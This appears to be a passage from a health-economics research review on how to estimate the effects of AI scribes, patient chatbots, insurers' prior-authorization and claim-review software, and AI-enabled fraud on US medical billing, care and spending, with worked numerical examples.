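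Evidence on billing is even scarcer for emergency departments. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* compared 1,881 visits at Stanford where the physician used an AI scribe with 8,463 where the physician didn't. Physicians spent 72.6 fewer seconds on notes when they used one, after adjustment for how urgent and complex the case was. The study did not measure billing.

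Because physicians switched the scribe on for easier patients, the researchers ran two checks. The first was a reasonable placebo test. They looked at tasks that a scribe shouldn't affect, such as entering orders, and found mostly no difference. For the second, they randomly shuffled the "scribe" and "no scribe" labels among each physician's visits 200 times and got an average effect near zero. Shuffling breaks the scribe's link to easier patients as well as its link to time saved, so the average would be near zero whether or not easier patients explained the time saved. The near-zero average is therefore not evidence against confounding, although the researchers took it as such. The test shows only that the 72.6 seconds is unlikely to be due to chance.

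### A chatbot for patients

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest design in this literature and tested a different kind of tool, a medical chatbot for patients. In this randomised trial, held in June 2025, a public hospital in Sichuan, China, sent a link to the chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked appointments online, so that they could consult it before seeing the doctor. The researchers compared 5,828 completed visits by patients with the link to 5,838 by patients without it who saw the same group of doctors.

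| Share of visits with | Average | Effect of the offer | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |

Patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had a link, so the effect of using it is about six times the effect of being offered it. The 27-point fall in prescriptions applies only to the kind of patient who accepts such an offer. Users were younger than non-users and more often male, employed and new to the hospital. It would be wrong to expect the same fall if every patient had a chatbot.

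Chen and colleagues used the conversation logs to explain the result. The chatbot attached a warning to 69.7% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicines, but it recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to developers' fear of liability, since a bad drug recommendation can lead to a lawsuit, while an unnecessary test costs the developer nothing. Six widely used models showed the same pattern when the researchers sent them the same questions, though the share of medicines they recommended without a warning ranged from 10% to 56%.

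Total spending barely changed. When the chatbot was offered, spending on drugs fell by about 6.8 yuan per visit and spending on tests rose by about 6.3 yuan, although the second estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. An insurer that looked only at total spending would have missed a substantial change in care.

The trial also tested for spillovers, which the scribe studies mostly did not. A third of the doctors saw no patients with chatbot access. Patients without access had similar outcomes whether or not their doctor also saw patients who had it, so doctors don't seem to have changed how they treated everyone else. But so few patients used the chatbot that each doctor had little exposure to its effects.

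The trial's main limitation is its setting. Consultations at this hospital last about nine minutes, patients go straight to specialists, and 44% of the patients were farmers, who may have had little experience with AI. Tests cost far more in the United States, so the same shift from drugs to tests could raise spending there. The trial does show that a tool can change utilization without changing any billing codes.

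### Why the estimates differ

The table converts the RVUs from Holmgren's and Aslim's studies to dollars at Medicare's 2025 conversion factor, so the two studies' monthly figures are comparable with each other. The other figures are those the studies or health systems reported.

| Source | Who had the scribe | Comparison group | Extra billing per clinician per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 1,809 clinicians, mostly volunteers | Clinicians without access | $167 |
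| Holmgren and colleagues | 698 volunteers | Physicians who didn't adopt | $254 |
| Fierce Healthcare, on FMOL Health | Users of the scribe | None | $862 |
| Aslim and colleagues | Physicians, by date of eligibility | Physicians still waiting | About $1,130 |
| Frost and colleagues | 23 selected clinicians | None | $2,629 |

Results vary partly because some measure the effect of offering clinicians a scribe and others the effect of using one. In the five-centre study, clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saw 1.02 more patients a week, while the other adopters saw 0.20 more, which could be chance. About a third of adopters were heavy users, so the average of 0.49 combines a larger increase with one near zero. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, from the Cleveland Clinic, also notes that benefits rise with use and that studies define "adoption"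 in different ways. But clinicians decide how much they use a scribe, and those with growing practices may use it more, so the difference between heavy and light users does not measure the effect of using it more.

The distinction can't explain why Aslim's estimate is the largest from the controlled studies. The estimate measures the effect of being eligible for the scribe, so including physicians who rarely used it should have lowered the estimate.

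The mix of clinicians also affects the estimates. In the five-centre study, nurse practitioners and physician assistants saw 1.94 more patients a week with a scribe, and resident physicians saw 2.56 more, although only 37 residents had one. Fully qualified physicians saw 0.24 more, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.57. Holmgren's estimate of 0.80, which covers only fully qualified physicians, is more than three times as large, but the two intervals overlap and chance could account for the difference.

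Pay is the most interesting but least tested explanation. Physicians in Aslim's network earn more when they produce more work RVUs, so they gain from using the time a scribe saves for extra visits and from accepting a higher billing code. UCSF set no productivity requirement for scribe users, and none of the five centres required extra bookings. These differences fit the pattern of results, but no study compares physicians on different contracts. A network with both salaried and bonus-paid doctors could make that comparison by running the same difference-in-differences analysis for each group.

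The products also differ, with some only drafting notes and others suggesting codes. McLeod's evaluators scored one vendor's notes higher in a blind test, 57 points to 44, but McLeod bought the other vendor's product. Reviewers preferred it partly for its broader functions, which included voice-guided help with billing and coding. *Large Language Models in Surgery* cites a study by Moura and colleagues of a service that combines AI with human scribes, in which financial productivity rose by 12.1% within 50 days. A study of one product is weak evidence of how another would affect billing, and vendors keep updating all of them.

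### What nobody has measured

The scribe studies estimate revenue from billed codes and Medicare's rates. They don't measure what private insurers paid after negotiating, downcoding or denying a claim, or how much patients owed. They also don't follow patients to the laboratory, pharmacy or hospital, though a scribe that helps a doctor notice a problem may lead to more tests this year and fewer hospital stays later. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health plans a national study that would include total spending.

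No study has compared billed levels with recordings of the visits, so the dispute between insurers and hospitals over upcoding remains unresolved. GAO, the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in July 2026 that the accuracy of these tools may be hard to verify and that their overall effect on health spending is uncertain. The studies also provide no evidence on the extra diagnoses that a scribe may add to the records of Medicare Advantage members.

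The largest gap in this evidence is hospital stays. All the controlled scribe studies cover outpatient or emergency visits, so they don't test the Blue Cross and Blue Shield estimate of $942 million, which concerns software that codes inpatient records.

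## How can the effects of insurers' AI on care and prices be estimated?

Clinics' AI tools tend to raise payments, while insurers use AI largely to hold them down. Researchers studying insurers' tools therefore have to look for harm in missed or delayed treatment and in costs shifted from insurers to doctors and patients.

### What the tools do

In prior authorization, a doctor sends the insurer a request with the patient's records before treatment, and the insurer approves or refuses it based on its coverage rules. After a refusal, the doctor can send more evidence or appeal. Software can read the records and approve easy cases immediately. In automated claim review, software checks the bill after treatment. The insurer then pays it, asks for the doctor's note, refuses payment, or downcodes it, which means paying for a lower-level service than the one billed. Cigna began downcoding high-level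 office visits in October 2025.

The best adoption figures come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state insurance regulators. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* covers 93 companies that answered questions from 16 states in early 2025. Of these, 84% used AI or machine learning somewhere in their business. Among companies selling plans to individuals, 71% were using or exploring it to manage utilization, 68% to approve prior authorization requests and 12% to deny them.

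These figures are a rough guide, because exploring a tool has no effect on patients. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites the same survey as showing that 92% of insurers used AI, planned to, or planned to explore it, but 84% were already using it, so about 8% were only planning or exploring. The survey also counts generalized linear models, a statistical technique from the 1970s, as machine learning, and it leaves out Medicare Advantage. Estimating an effect requires the date when a particular tool began handling a particular decision. Even that may not be enough, because 55% of the insurers use components from outside vendors, and one vendor's update can change several insurers' decisions on the same day.

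### Medicare's experiment with prior authorization

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization until January 2026, when CMS launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The model is due to run through 2031. Private technology companies review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI. Software can approve a request, but a clinician must review every refusal. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the companies began taking requests on 5 January for services provided from 15 January. A doctor can skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

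The listed services include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, neck fusion, some knee surgery and skin substitutes, which are products for wounds that won't heal. Skin substitutes are included only in states with an active local coverage rule for them. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) notes that CMS postponed two services on the original list, deep brain stimulation and a spinal decompression procedure.

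CMS chose the states partly because they would be easy to compare with others. Regional contractors process Medicare's claims and write many local coverage rules, so a good comparison state has the same contractor but is not in WISeR. Ohio can be compared with Kentucky, New Jersey with Pennsylvania, and Washington with Oregon. However, patients may cross the border for treatment. If 5 of every 100 New Jersey patients get their injection in Pennsylvania instead, and researchers count injections by where they took place, use falls by 5 in one state and rises by 5 in the other. The study would then estimate a drop of 10, even though no patient had gone without. Counting injections by the patient's home address solves this.

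The choice of outcomes is harder, because some obvious ones don't exist in the comparison states.

| Outcome | Problem | Better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests approved | Comparison states have no requests, and doctors may stop asking when they expect a refusal | Share of patients with the relevant diagnosis who get the service |
| Time to a decision | Comparison states have no decisions | Time from the first visit for the problem to treatment |
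| Substitute services | Patients may turn to something more expensive or riskier | Surgery and new painkiller prescriptions among the same patients |
| Later hospital stays | Very few of a state's patients use the services | Stays among patients with the diagnosis |

The last row matters most for finding harm. KFF counts 207,500 people in the six states who used a WISeR service in 2024, out of 6.4 million in traditional Medicare there. Suppose 15% of those users, about 31,000 people, go without the service, and one in 20 of them is hospitalized as a result. That would add about 1,550 hospital stays. If the 6.4 million people normally have 200 stays per 1,000 people a year, or 1.28 million in total, the increase would be 0.12%, which is too small to detect by comparing whole states.

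Total spending would also be misleading because of skin substitutes, which made up 83% of Medicare's spending on WISeR services in 2024. On 1 January 2026, two weeks before the authorization rule took effect, CMS cut their price nationwide, and it expects spending on them to fall by nearly 90%. In 2024, Medicare spent $674 per member on them in Oklahoma, $143 in Ohio and $310 nationally. A 90% cut would lower spending by $607 per member in Oklahoma and $279 nationally, so in a dollar comparison WISeR would appear to save $328 per member in Oklahoma even if it had no effect. In Ohio, it would appear to raise spending by $150 per member. Comparing percentage changes would only partly solve the problem, because moving to a single national price means a larger percentage cut in states where the old price was higher. Researchers should exclude skin substitutes or study them separately.

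CMS needs a counterfactual too, because it pays the companies a share of the savings. Its original plan multiplied the number of requests that never led to a paid claim by the average payment for that service, then subtracted the share of claims that Medicare's contractors used to refuse. With 100 refusals, an average payment of $1,000 and a 3% historical refusal rate, the estimated saving is $97,000. This method leaves out doctors who never send a request because they expect a refusal, which would make the true saving larger. It also leaves out the care that refused patients get instead. If 10 of the 100 have a $10,000 operation, Medicare spends $100,000 on those operations and loses money overall. CMS amended the payment method in December 2025, according to the version history of its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026).

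### The first results

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first estimates in October 2026. They used Epic Cosmos, a database of electronic health records, to compare monthly use of the services by traditional Medicare patients in the six states with use in the other states and Washington, DC. The data cover January 2024 through June 2026. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* gives the main results.

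| Change relative to other states | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −21% | −9% | −15% |
| Other targeted services | −21% | −18% | About −20% |

The drop is large and coincided with the rule, so prior authorization almost certainly caused most of it. The researchers also found no significant change in the use of services that CMS had planned to include but never did. This placebo test is sensible but probably weak, since the two postponed services account for under 1% of spending on the list, according to KFF. One of them treats spinal stenosis, as steroid injections sometimes do, so its use could even rise if patients switched from injections.

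It is less clear whether patients lost care, because delays alone can cause a drop. Suppose doctors in a region give 100 injections a week, and the new rule makes every patient wait three weeks longer. In the first 13 weeks they give 1,000 injections instead of 1,300, a fall of 23%, although every patient will eventually get one. The count returns to normal in the second quarter.

The real figures fall short by 15% over 26 weeks, or about four weeks' worth of injections. If the average wait had grown by four weeks by the end of June, that would account for the whole shortfall. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) cites an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, where procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. The hospital association that ran the survey has an interest in the result, and Washington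 may be worse than the other states. But government letters also describe long waits. In February, CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. Ohio's online portal, due on 5 January, was still not working when its extended deadline passed on 5 February.

Some patients may also have had their injections early. CMS announced the model in June 2025, which gave doctors six months to bring treatments forward. Early treatment would raise use just before the rule and lower it just after, and the effect would then fade, as it did for injections. A monthly chart would show whether use in the six states rose in December and early January. On the other hand, the first quarter includes two weeks before the rule applied. If use was normal in those weeks, it fell by about 25% in the other eleven, not 21%.

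To separate refusals from delays, researchers could follow everyone who sees a doctor about the same back problem and count how many have had an injection after three, six and twelve months. If the gap between the states closes by month twelve, patients mostly waited for the injection, and if it stays open, they went without it. This wouldn't show whether they needed the injection. In Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Neprash says this is the key question that she and Barnett can't yet answer.

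Complaints suggest which outcomes to measure, but they can't be used to estimate the effects of insurers' AI because the people who complain are not a representative sample. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. According to the article, the pages show widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm. *Delays, tech failures abound in CMS' WISeR AI prior auth pilot* (Muoio, 2026) covers the same pages, so the two articles are one piece of evidence.

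Six states are also a small sample, however many patients they contain, and CMS did not pick them at random. Each state has its own company, so if the effect is larger in Ohio than in Texas, researchers won't know whether the state or the company explains the difference.

### Is it the AI?

Neprash and Barnett estimated the effect of introducing prior authorization run by technology companies. Isolating the AI's effect would require a comparison with prior authorization run by people, but WISeR has no group reviewed that way.

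Medicare's older programmes suggest that human reviewers can also produce a large drop in spending. CMS says that prior authorization for a few hospital outpatient services, such as eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, contributed to a 31% fall in half-yearly spending on them, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million four years later. However, this is a before-and-after comparison that spans the pandemic. CMS also cites an evaluation of prior authorization for repeated ambulance trips, which found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. That is reassuring about ambulance trips but provides little evidence about back pain.

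A company could best isolate the AI's effect by randomly assigning doctors to AI-assisted or human-only review. Assigning doctors rather than individual requests would also capture any drop in requests from doctors who learn that the software refuses certain cases. An insurer could randomly assign its own members in the same way.

CMS also plans to exempt providers from review if nearly all their requests are approved, and its 2025 plan set the threshold at 90%. A doctor with 91% of requests approved is much like one with 89%, so researchers could compare how the two groups' use of the services changes once only the first group is exempt. This would estimate the effect of being reviewed without comparing six states with the rest. The method would fail if doctors held back doubtful requests to reach 90%, and there may be too few doctors near the threshold.

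Congress may create another test by ending WISeR. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would bar spending on the programme. The bill stalled, but Congress could return to the question when the current funding law expires on 11 December 2026. If Congress ends the programme, use of the services it covers should rebound in the six states and nowhere else. A rebound well above the old level would mean that patients had been waiting for care.

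### nH Predict and care after hospital

The best-known dispute over an insurer's algorithm concerns the use of nH Predict in Medicare Advantage. The program, made by UnitedHealth Group's naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need a nursing home or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. People often confuse three kinds of evidence about it.

One is an allegation in a November 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The families of two patients who had died claimed that the company used the tool to cut off care that doctors thought necessary, and that the tool had an error rate of 90%. UnitedHealth replied that the tool guides its staff and does not make coverage decisions. The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that is 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the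 other 9,980 denials were wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high, but many people with strong cases are too ill to appeal.

In October 2024, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported, based on insurers' records, that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. This is solid evidence that the denial rate doubled, but weaker evidence of the cause. Some insurers relaxed prior authorization early in the pandemic, so the 2020 rate may have been unusually low. The evidence is not enough to support KFF's reference to algorithms that "substantially increased denial rates".

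No one has published the third kind, a causal estimate of what the tool did to patients. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) reports that blanket denials with AI have increased and have led to lawsuits and congressional inquiries, but neither the lawsuits nor the inquiries show what would have happened without the software. Because Medicare Advantage plans began using the tool on different dates, a study could compare patients leaving the same hospitals, some in plans that had started and some in plans that had not, and measure days in a nursing home, returns to hospital and deaths. With the insurer's internal data, researchers could also check whether payment tends to stop on the exact day the program predicted. Patients recover at different rates, so a spike on that day would be strong evidence that staff were following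 the software.

### Downcoding

Cigna's policy is easier to study because the same doctors at a clinic, using the same scribe, treat patients from several insurers. The clinic's patients with other insurers can serve as the comparison group.

In an invented example, clinics bill half of their visits at level 4 or 5 before October 2025, and every insurer pays them as billed. A year later, clinics bill 48% of Cigna visits at those levels and Cigna pays 38% at those levels, while for other insurers both figures are 51%. The effect on payment is (38 − 50) − (51 − 50) = −13 points. Doctors billing Cigna lower accounts for 3 of those points, since (48 − 50) − (51 − 50) = −3, and Cigna lowering what they billed accounts for the other 10. A researcher who saw only the paid claims could not separate the two. If doctors responded by billing every insurer lower, the comparison would understate the effect.

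Whether an insurer was right to lower a payment depends on the notes, so the blind chart audits that test providers' codes can also test insurers' changes to them. The audit should include claims the insurer left alone, because a policy that checks only level 4 and 5 claims can wrongly lower payments but can't raise those that were too low. Suppose software reviews 1,000 correct level 4 claims and wrongly lowers 5% of them to level 3. At Medicare's rates, the doctors lose 50 × $40.42 = $2,021. If the doctors also billed 50 visits at level 3 that should have been level 4, the software never reviews those claims, and the doctors don't recover the $2,021 they underbilled.

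### Payments set by software

Software also helps insurers decide what to pay doctors and hospitals outside their networks, with whom they have no agreed price. The largest vendor is MultiPlan, which renamed itself Claritev in 2025. An insurer sends it a bill, and the software recommends a payment. Employers often pay a fee equal to a percentage of the difference between the bill and the payment, so a lower recommendation means a larger fee. Where the law allows, the provider can then charge the patient the rest. Providers have sued, alleging that competing insurers use the shared software to jointly keep payments down.

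An invented $1,000 bill shows why a price study can't stop at the insurer's payment.

| | Insurer's old method | Software, with a 30% fee |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's plan pays the provider | $600 | $250 |
| Employer's plan pays the fee | $0 | $225 |
| Patient may owe | $400 | $750 |
| Total | $1,000 | $1,225 |

The payment to the provider fell by 58%, but the plan saved only 21%, and the patient and the plan together could pay more than before. Many providers would write off part of the balance, so a study needs data on what patients actually paid.

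The study would also need the date when each employer's plan began using the software. Because the rollout was staggered, plans that had not yet switched would be the comparison group, for the same services in the same areas. The main outcomes would be the payment, the fee, the patient's share and whether patients stopped using out-of-network providers. Another outcome would be in-network prices, where the software could have a spillover effect on claims it never processed. Those prices may fall because a hospital that expects little for out-of-network care has less reason to refuse a low offer from the insurer.

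If several insurers in a city start using the same tool, its effect may depend on how many of them use it. The best evidence on this comes from the petrol market.

### Finding adopters in their behaviour

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2020) studied German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to the authorities. Pricing software became widely available there around 2017, but no public record showed which stations had bought it, so the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. For each station they tracked how often it changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival's change. They looked for structural breaks, or abrupt shifts, in each of these three measures and classed a station as an adopter if at least two broke at around the same time.

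They then compared profit margins. Stations that adopt might be those whose margins were about to rise anyway, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted, which reflects decisions at headquarters more than conditions at one station. In their 2020 working paper, adoption raised margins by 9% on average, with the increase limited to stations that had competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted and rose by 28% if both did. The increase took about a year to appear, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other.

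The method could work on medical claims if the pattern used to identify adopters is different from the outcome being measured. The German researchers identified adopters from the timing and size of price changes, then measured margins. A researcher who identifies AI-using hospitals by a jump in complex codes, and then measures complex codes, will find an effect whether or not the hospitals use AI. Picking out the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth is the same mistake.

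One sign that an insurer uses AI might be the time between receiving a claim and deciding it, since software can refuse claims within seconds. Another might be the number of different amounts the insurer pays for the same service in the same area. Claims contain few good signs of AI scribes, but clinical notes might contain some, because their length and phrasing can change overnight. Contracts and new payment rules also cause sudden changes, so a change on the same date across many unrelated providers should be treated as weak evidence of AI adoption.

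Misclassifying hospitals would make the estimate too small, but researchers can correct for it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 hospitals adopt a tool that adds $4 per visit, and the test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags 310 hospitals, of which 240 (77%) have the tool. Among the 690 it doesn't flag, 60 (9%) have it. Comparing flagged with unflagged hospitals then gives $4 × (0.774 − 0.087) = $2.75. If researchers know the test's error rates from a smaller set of hospitals with known adoption dates, they can divide by the difference in adoption rates, 0.687, to recover the $4. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to how much the tool raises billing.

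### When both sides adopt at once

Hospitals and insurers have been adopting AI in the same years, partly in response to each other. An insurer that sees visit levels rise may buy software to lower them, and a clinic facing more refusals may buy software to write stronger notes. Suppose the average payment per visit is as follows.

| | Insurer has no review software | Insurer has review software |
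|---|---|---|
| Clinic has no scribe | $100 | $98 |
| Clinic has a scribe | $106 | $101 |

Each tool's effect depends on whether the other is in use. The scribe adds $6 where insurers don't review claims and $3 where they do, and the review software takes $2 from clinics without a scribe and $5 from clinics with one. If every clinic and every insurer adopts at the same time, a researcher sees only the change from $100 to $101 and may wrongly conclude that AI hardly matters.

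Claims from many clinics and many insurers can cover all four combinations of clinics with and without an AI scribe and insurers with and without review software. To estimate the effect of the review software, researchers can compare insurers with and without it at the same clinic in the same month, since the clinic uses the same scribe for all its patients. To estimate the effect of the scribe, they can compare clinics with and without one that bill the same insurer in the same month. Both comparisons require knowing when clinics and insurers adopted their software, and insurers' adoption dates are harder to find. The timing of adoption can also bias the estimates, because an insurer may start its reviews at the clinics whose billing is rising fastest.

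An experiment would avoid that problem. A health system could give scribes to a random half of its doctors, and an insurer could apply its review software to a random half of the claims from each group of doctors, so that all four combinations occur. The trial would need to be large, because detecting that review reduces the scribe's effect by $3 takes about four times as many doctors as detecting a $3 effect of the scribe itself.

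## How can AI's effect on fraud be estimated when most fraud goes undetected?

Researchers mostly see the fraud that investigators catch, so they cannot count all of it the way they can count every level 4 visit, regardless of why it was billed at that level. Investigators are adopting AI at the same time as the people they pursue.

### What counts as fraud

The main criminal statute, section 1347 of title 18 of the US Code, covers anyone who knowingly and willfully carries out a scheme to defraud a health insurer, public or private. The civil False Claims Act, which protects federal programmes, also covers people who submit false claims through deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. They can owe three times the government's loss.

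A clinic that picks a wrong billing code by mistake may have to repay the money, but it hasn't committed fraud. A clinic that uses software to find every real condition in its patients' charts is coding aggressively but lawfully. AI makes it harder to tell where fraud begins. A doctor who signs hundreds of AI-drafted notes without reading them may not know that some describe exams that never happened, but a court could still call that reckless. In February 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published compliance guidance for Medicare Advantage plans. According to HCC Buddy's *OIG's first MA compliance guidance since 1999 names AI EHR prompts*, the practices the guidance treats as fraud and abuse include AI prompts to physicians to add diagnoses that raise a plan's payment.

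Economists care less about intent. Leder-Luis and Malani (2025), in *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud*, define fraud by the gaps between the care an insurer covers, the care a provider delivers and the care the provider bills. Leder-Luis (2026), in *Fighting Health Care Fraud*, gives examples with different consequences. A supplier that bills for a brace it never sent takes money but uses almost no other resources. A genetic test that the patient didn't need also uses a laboratory's time. A nursing home that bills for round-the-clock care but abandons the patient can cause injury. Researchers who estimate AI's effect on "fraud" should specify which of these they include.

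### Why recorded fraud is a poor outcome

Recorded fraud is true fraud multiplied by the share that investigators detect. The invented figures below show how little the recorded number can tell.

| | True cases | Detection rate | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Better detection, same fraud | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |
| More fraud, same detection | 1,500 | 10% | 150 |
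| More fraud, better hidden | 1,500 | 6% | 90 |

In the second row, recorded fraud rises by half although true fraud does not rise. In the last row, recorded fraud falls by 10% although true fraud rises by half.

A comparison group doesn't remove the problem, because a difference-in-differences study of recorded cases estimates AI's combined effect on true fraud and on detection.

AI plausibly affects both how much fraud occurs and how much of it is detected. Boston University says an algorithm by Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu, which flags hospitals with suspicious billing patterns, finds fraudulent hospitals eight times as well as random selection. If 2 in 100 hospitals were fraudulent, auditors would find about 2 by visiting 100 at random, and might find 16 by visiting 100 that the algorithm flagged. But insurers have long checked doubtful claims by asking for the medical record, and a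 language model can now write a fake one. In Becker's *Fabricated medical records may be the real AI fraud threat*, Kurt Spear, who runs financial investigations at the insurer Highmark Blue Cross Blue Shield, calls fabricated records one of the most pressing problems.

### What the official figures show

The Justice Department announces a national round of health care fraud charges each summer. The 2025 round had 324 defendants and $14.6 billion in alleged fraud, according to CMS's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025). The 2026 round had 455 defendants and $6.5 billion, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (2026). The number of defendants rose by 40% while the amount of alleged fraud fell by 55%, so whether fraud appears to have grown depends on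 which measure is used. More states took part in 2026 than ever before, which would raise the number of defendants even if fraud had stayed the same.

The dollar total fell because one investigation, Operation Gold Rush, accounted for $10.6 billion of the 2025 total. Its defendants allegedly bought dozens of medical supply companies through straw owners and billed Medicare for urinary catheters and other equipment, using the stolen identities of more than a million Americans. The announcement doesn't mention AI in that scheme.

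Prosecutors in Illinois charged five people who allegedly used AI to create fake recordings of Medicare patients consenting to receive products. The defendants allegedly sold the patients' details to laboratories and equipment companies, which billed for things the patients hadn't asked for or received.

| 2025 case | Amount billed | Amount insurers paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gold Rush | $10.6 billion | about $0.94 billion | 9% |
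| Fake consent recordings | $703 million | $418 million | 59% |

Gold Rush was 15 times as large by amount billed but just over twice as large by amount paid, because Medicare stopped nearly all of its own payments and the losses fell mostly on supplemental insurers. The headline totals are amounts billed, so they greatly overstate what fraud cost.

The recordings case is good evidence that criminals have used AI, if the allegations hold up. It accounts for 5% of the 2025 total by amount billed, but neither the $703 million nor the $418 million measures what AI added. The defendants also needed stolen or deceptively obtained patient data and dozens of companies with hidden owners, and without AI they might have hired actors to fake the recordings.

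Money recovered in court is an even slower measure. Tillipman (2026) told a House committee that False Claims Act settlements and judgments reached a record $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025, more than $5.7 billion of it from health care. These cases take years, so little of the 2025 record can concern AI tools that spread in 2024. In one group of lawsuits over unnecessary hospital stays for spine surgery, the first whistleblower sued in 2005 and the first hospital settled in 2008. Recoveries also depend on which cases prosecutors choose. Leder-Luis and Malani find that public anti-fraud litigation depends on prosecutors' budgets and on the money, political credit or career benefits a case brings.

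Figures from outside government are weaker still. *The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud* (2026) cites a 475% yearly increase in voice-cloning attacks on insurers and a 311% increase in synthetic identity documents in North America. Without a starting number, a 475% rise could mean going from 4 attacks to 23 or from 4,000 to 23,000. Both figures can include only detected attempts, and neither is specific to medical claims. The article also mentions the AI recordings alongside $1.17 billion of telemedicine and genetic-testing fraud, but the Justice Department described the recordings only in the $703 million case.

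### Random audits

The results of a random audit don't depend on which claims investigators choose to examine, because every claim has a known chance of selection. Medicare runs one every year. According to CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*, reviewers draw a stratified random sample of traditional Medicare's claims, ask providers for the records and check whether Medicare should have paid. For fiscal 2025, they estimated that 6.55% of payments, or $28.83 billion, were improper. The rate was 3.15% for hospital stays under the DRG system and 24.12% for medical equipment.

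CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) states that improper payment rates aren't fraud rates. For most improper payments, the reviewer had too little paperwork to decide whether the payment was proper. In Medicaid, insufficient documentation accounted for 77% of improper payments.

Random selection still matters because targeted audits can overstate how common errors are. When the health department's inspector general reviewed high-risk diagnosis codes at Medicare Advantage plans, about 83% lacked sufficient documentation, according to Medical Economics (2026). The yearly estimate of improper payments to such plans, which uses random selection, is 6.09%. The first figure is a share of codes and the second is a share of dollars, but most of the gap is probably because the auditors chose codes likely to be wrong.

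The Medicare audit has the same weakness as a chart audit, because it checks claims against documents that AI may have written. Comparing audits from before and after AI tools spread could therefore miss an increase in fraud.

| Of 1,000 audited claims | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claims with missing paperwork | 40 | 20 |
| False claims that reviewers catch | 10 | 5 |
| False claims with convincing records | 10 | 25 |
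| Measured improper rate | 5% | 2.5% |
| True fraud rate | 2% | 3% |

The measured rate halves because clinics now produce better notes, including the ones that dishonest clinics forge. To detect fraud, an audit would have to check something the biller can't write, for example by phoning the patient to ask whether the visit took place.

The audit would also have to be large. If 1% of claims are false without AI and 1.5% with it, a simple comparison needs about 7,700 audited claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The real number would be higher because false claims cluster in a few firms. Medicare's audit is also slow. The fiscal 2025 rate covers claims from July 2023 to June 2024, so on the same timetable, claims from the second half of 2025, when AI scribes were spreading widely, will first appear in the fiscal 2027 rate.

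### Sudden changes in enforcement

Researchers can also learn about undetected fraud from the claims that disappear when rules tighten. The best example comes from ambulance rides to dialysis. Patients with kidney failure typically travel to dialysis three times a week, and Medicare pays for an ambulance only if no other transport is safe. Ambulance companies billed Medicare for patients who were well enough to go by car, and sometimes paid them to ride. From 2003 to 2017, Medicare spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million ambulance rides for dialysis patients. *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of stopping the unnecessary rides.

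One was prior authorization, which Medicare introduced in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina in December 2014 and in five more states and Washington, DC, in January 2016. The other was prosecution, for which the researchers collected 69 lawsuits and their dates. They ran event studies on the country's federal court districts, covering the two years before and the two years after each change.

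Prior authorization cut payments for the rides by 68%, immediately and for the full two years. The standard error implies a range from about 36% to 84%, but newer difference-in-differences estimators gave similar results, and emergency rides, which the rule didn't cover, didn't change. The first criminal case in a district cut payments by 19%, though that estimate is only marginally significant. Civil cases had no detectable effect.

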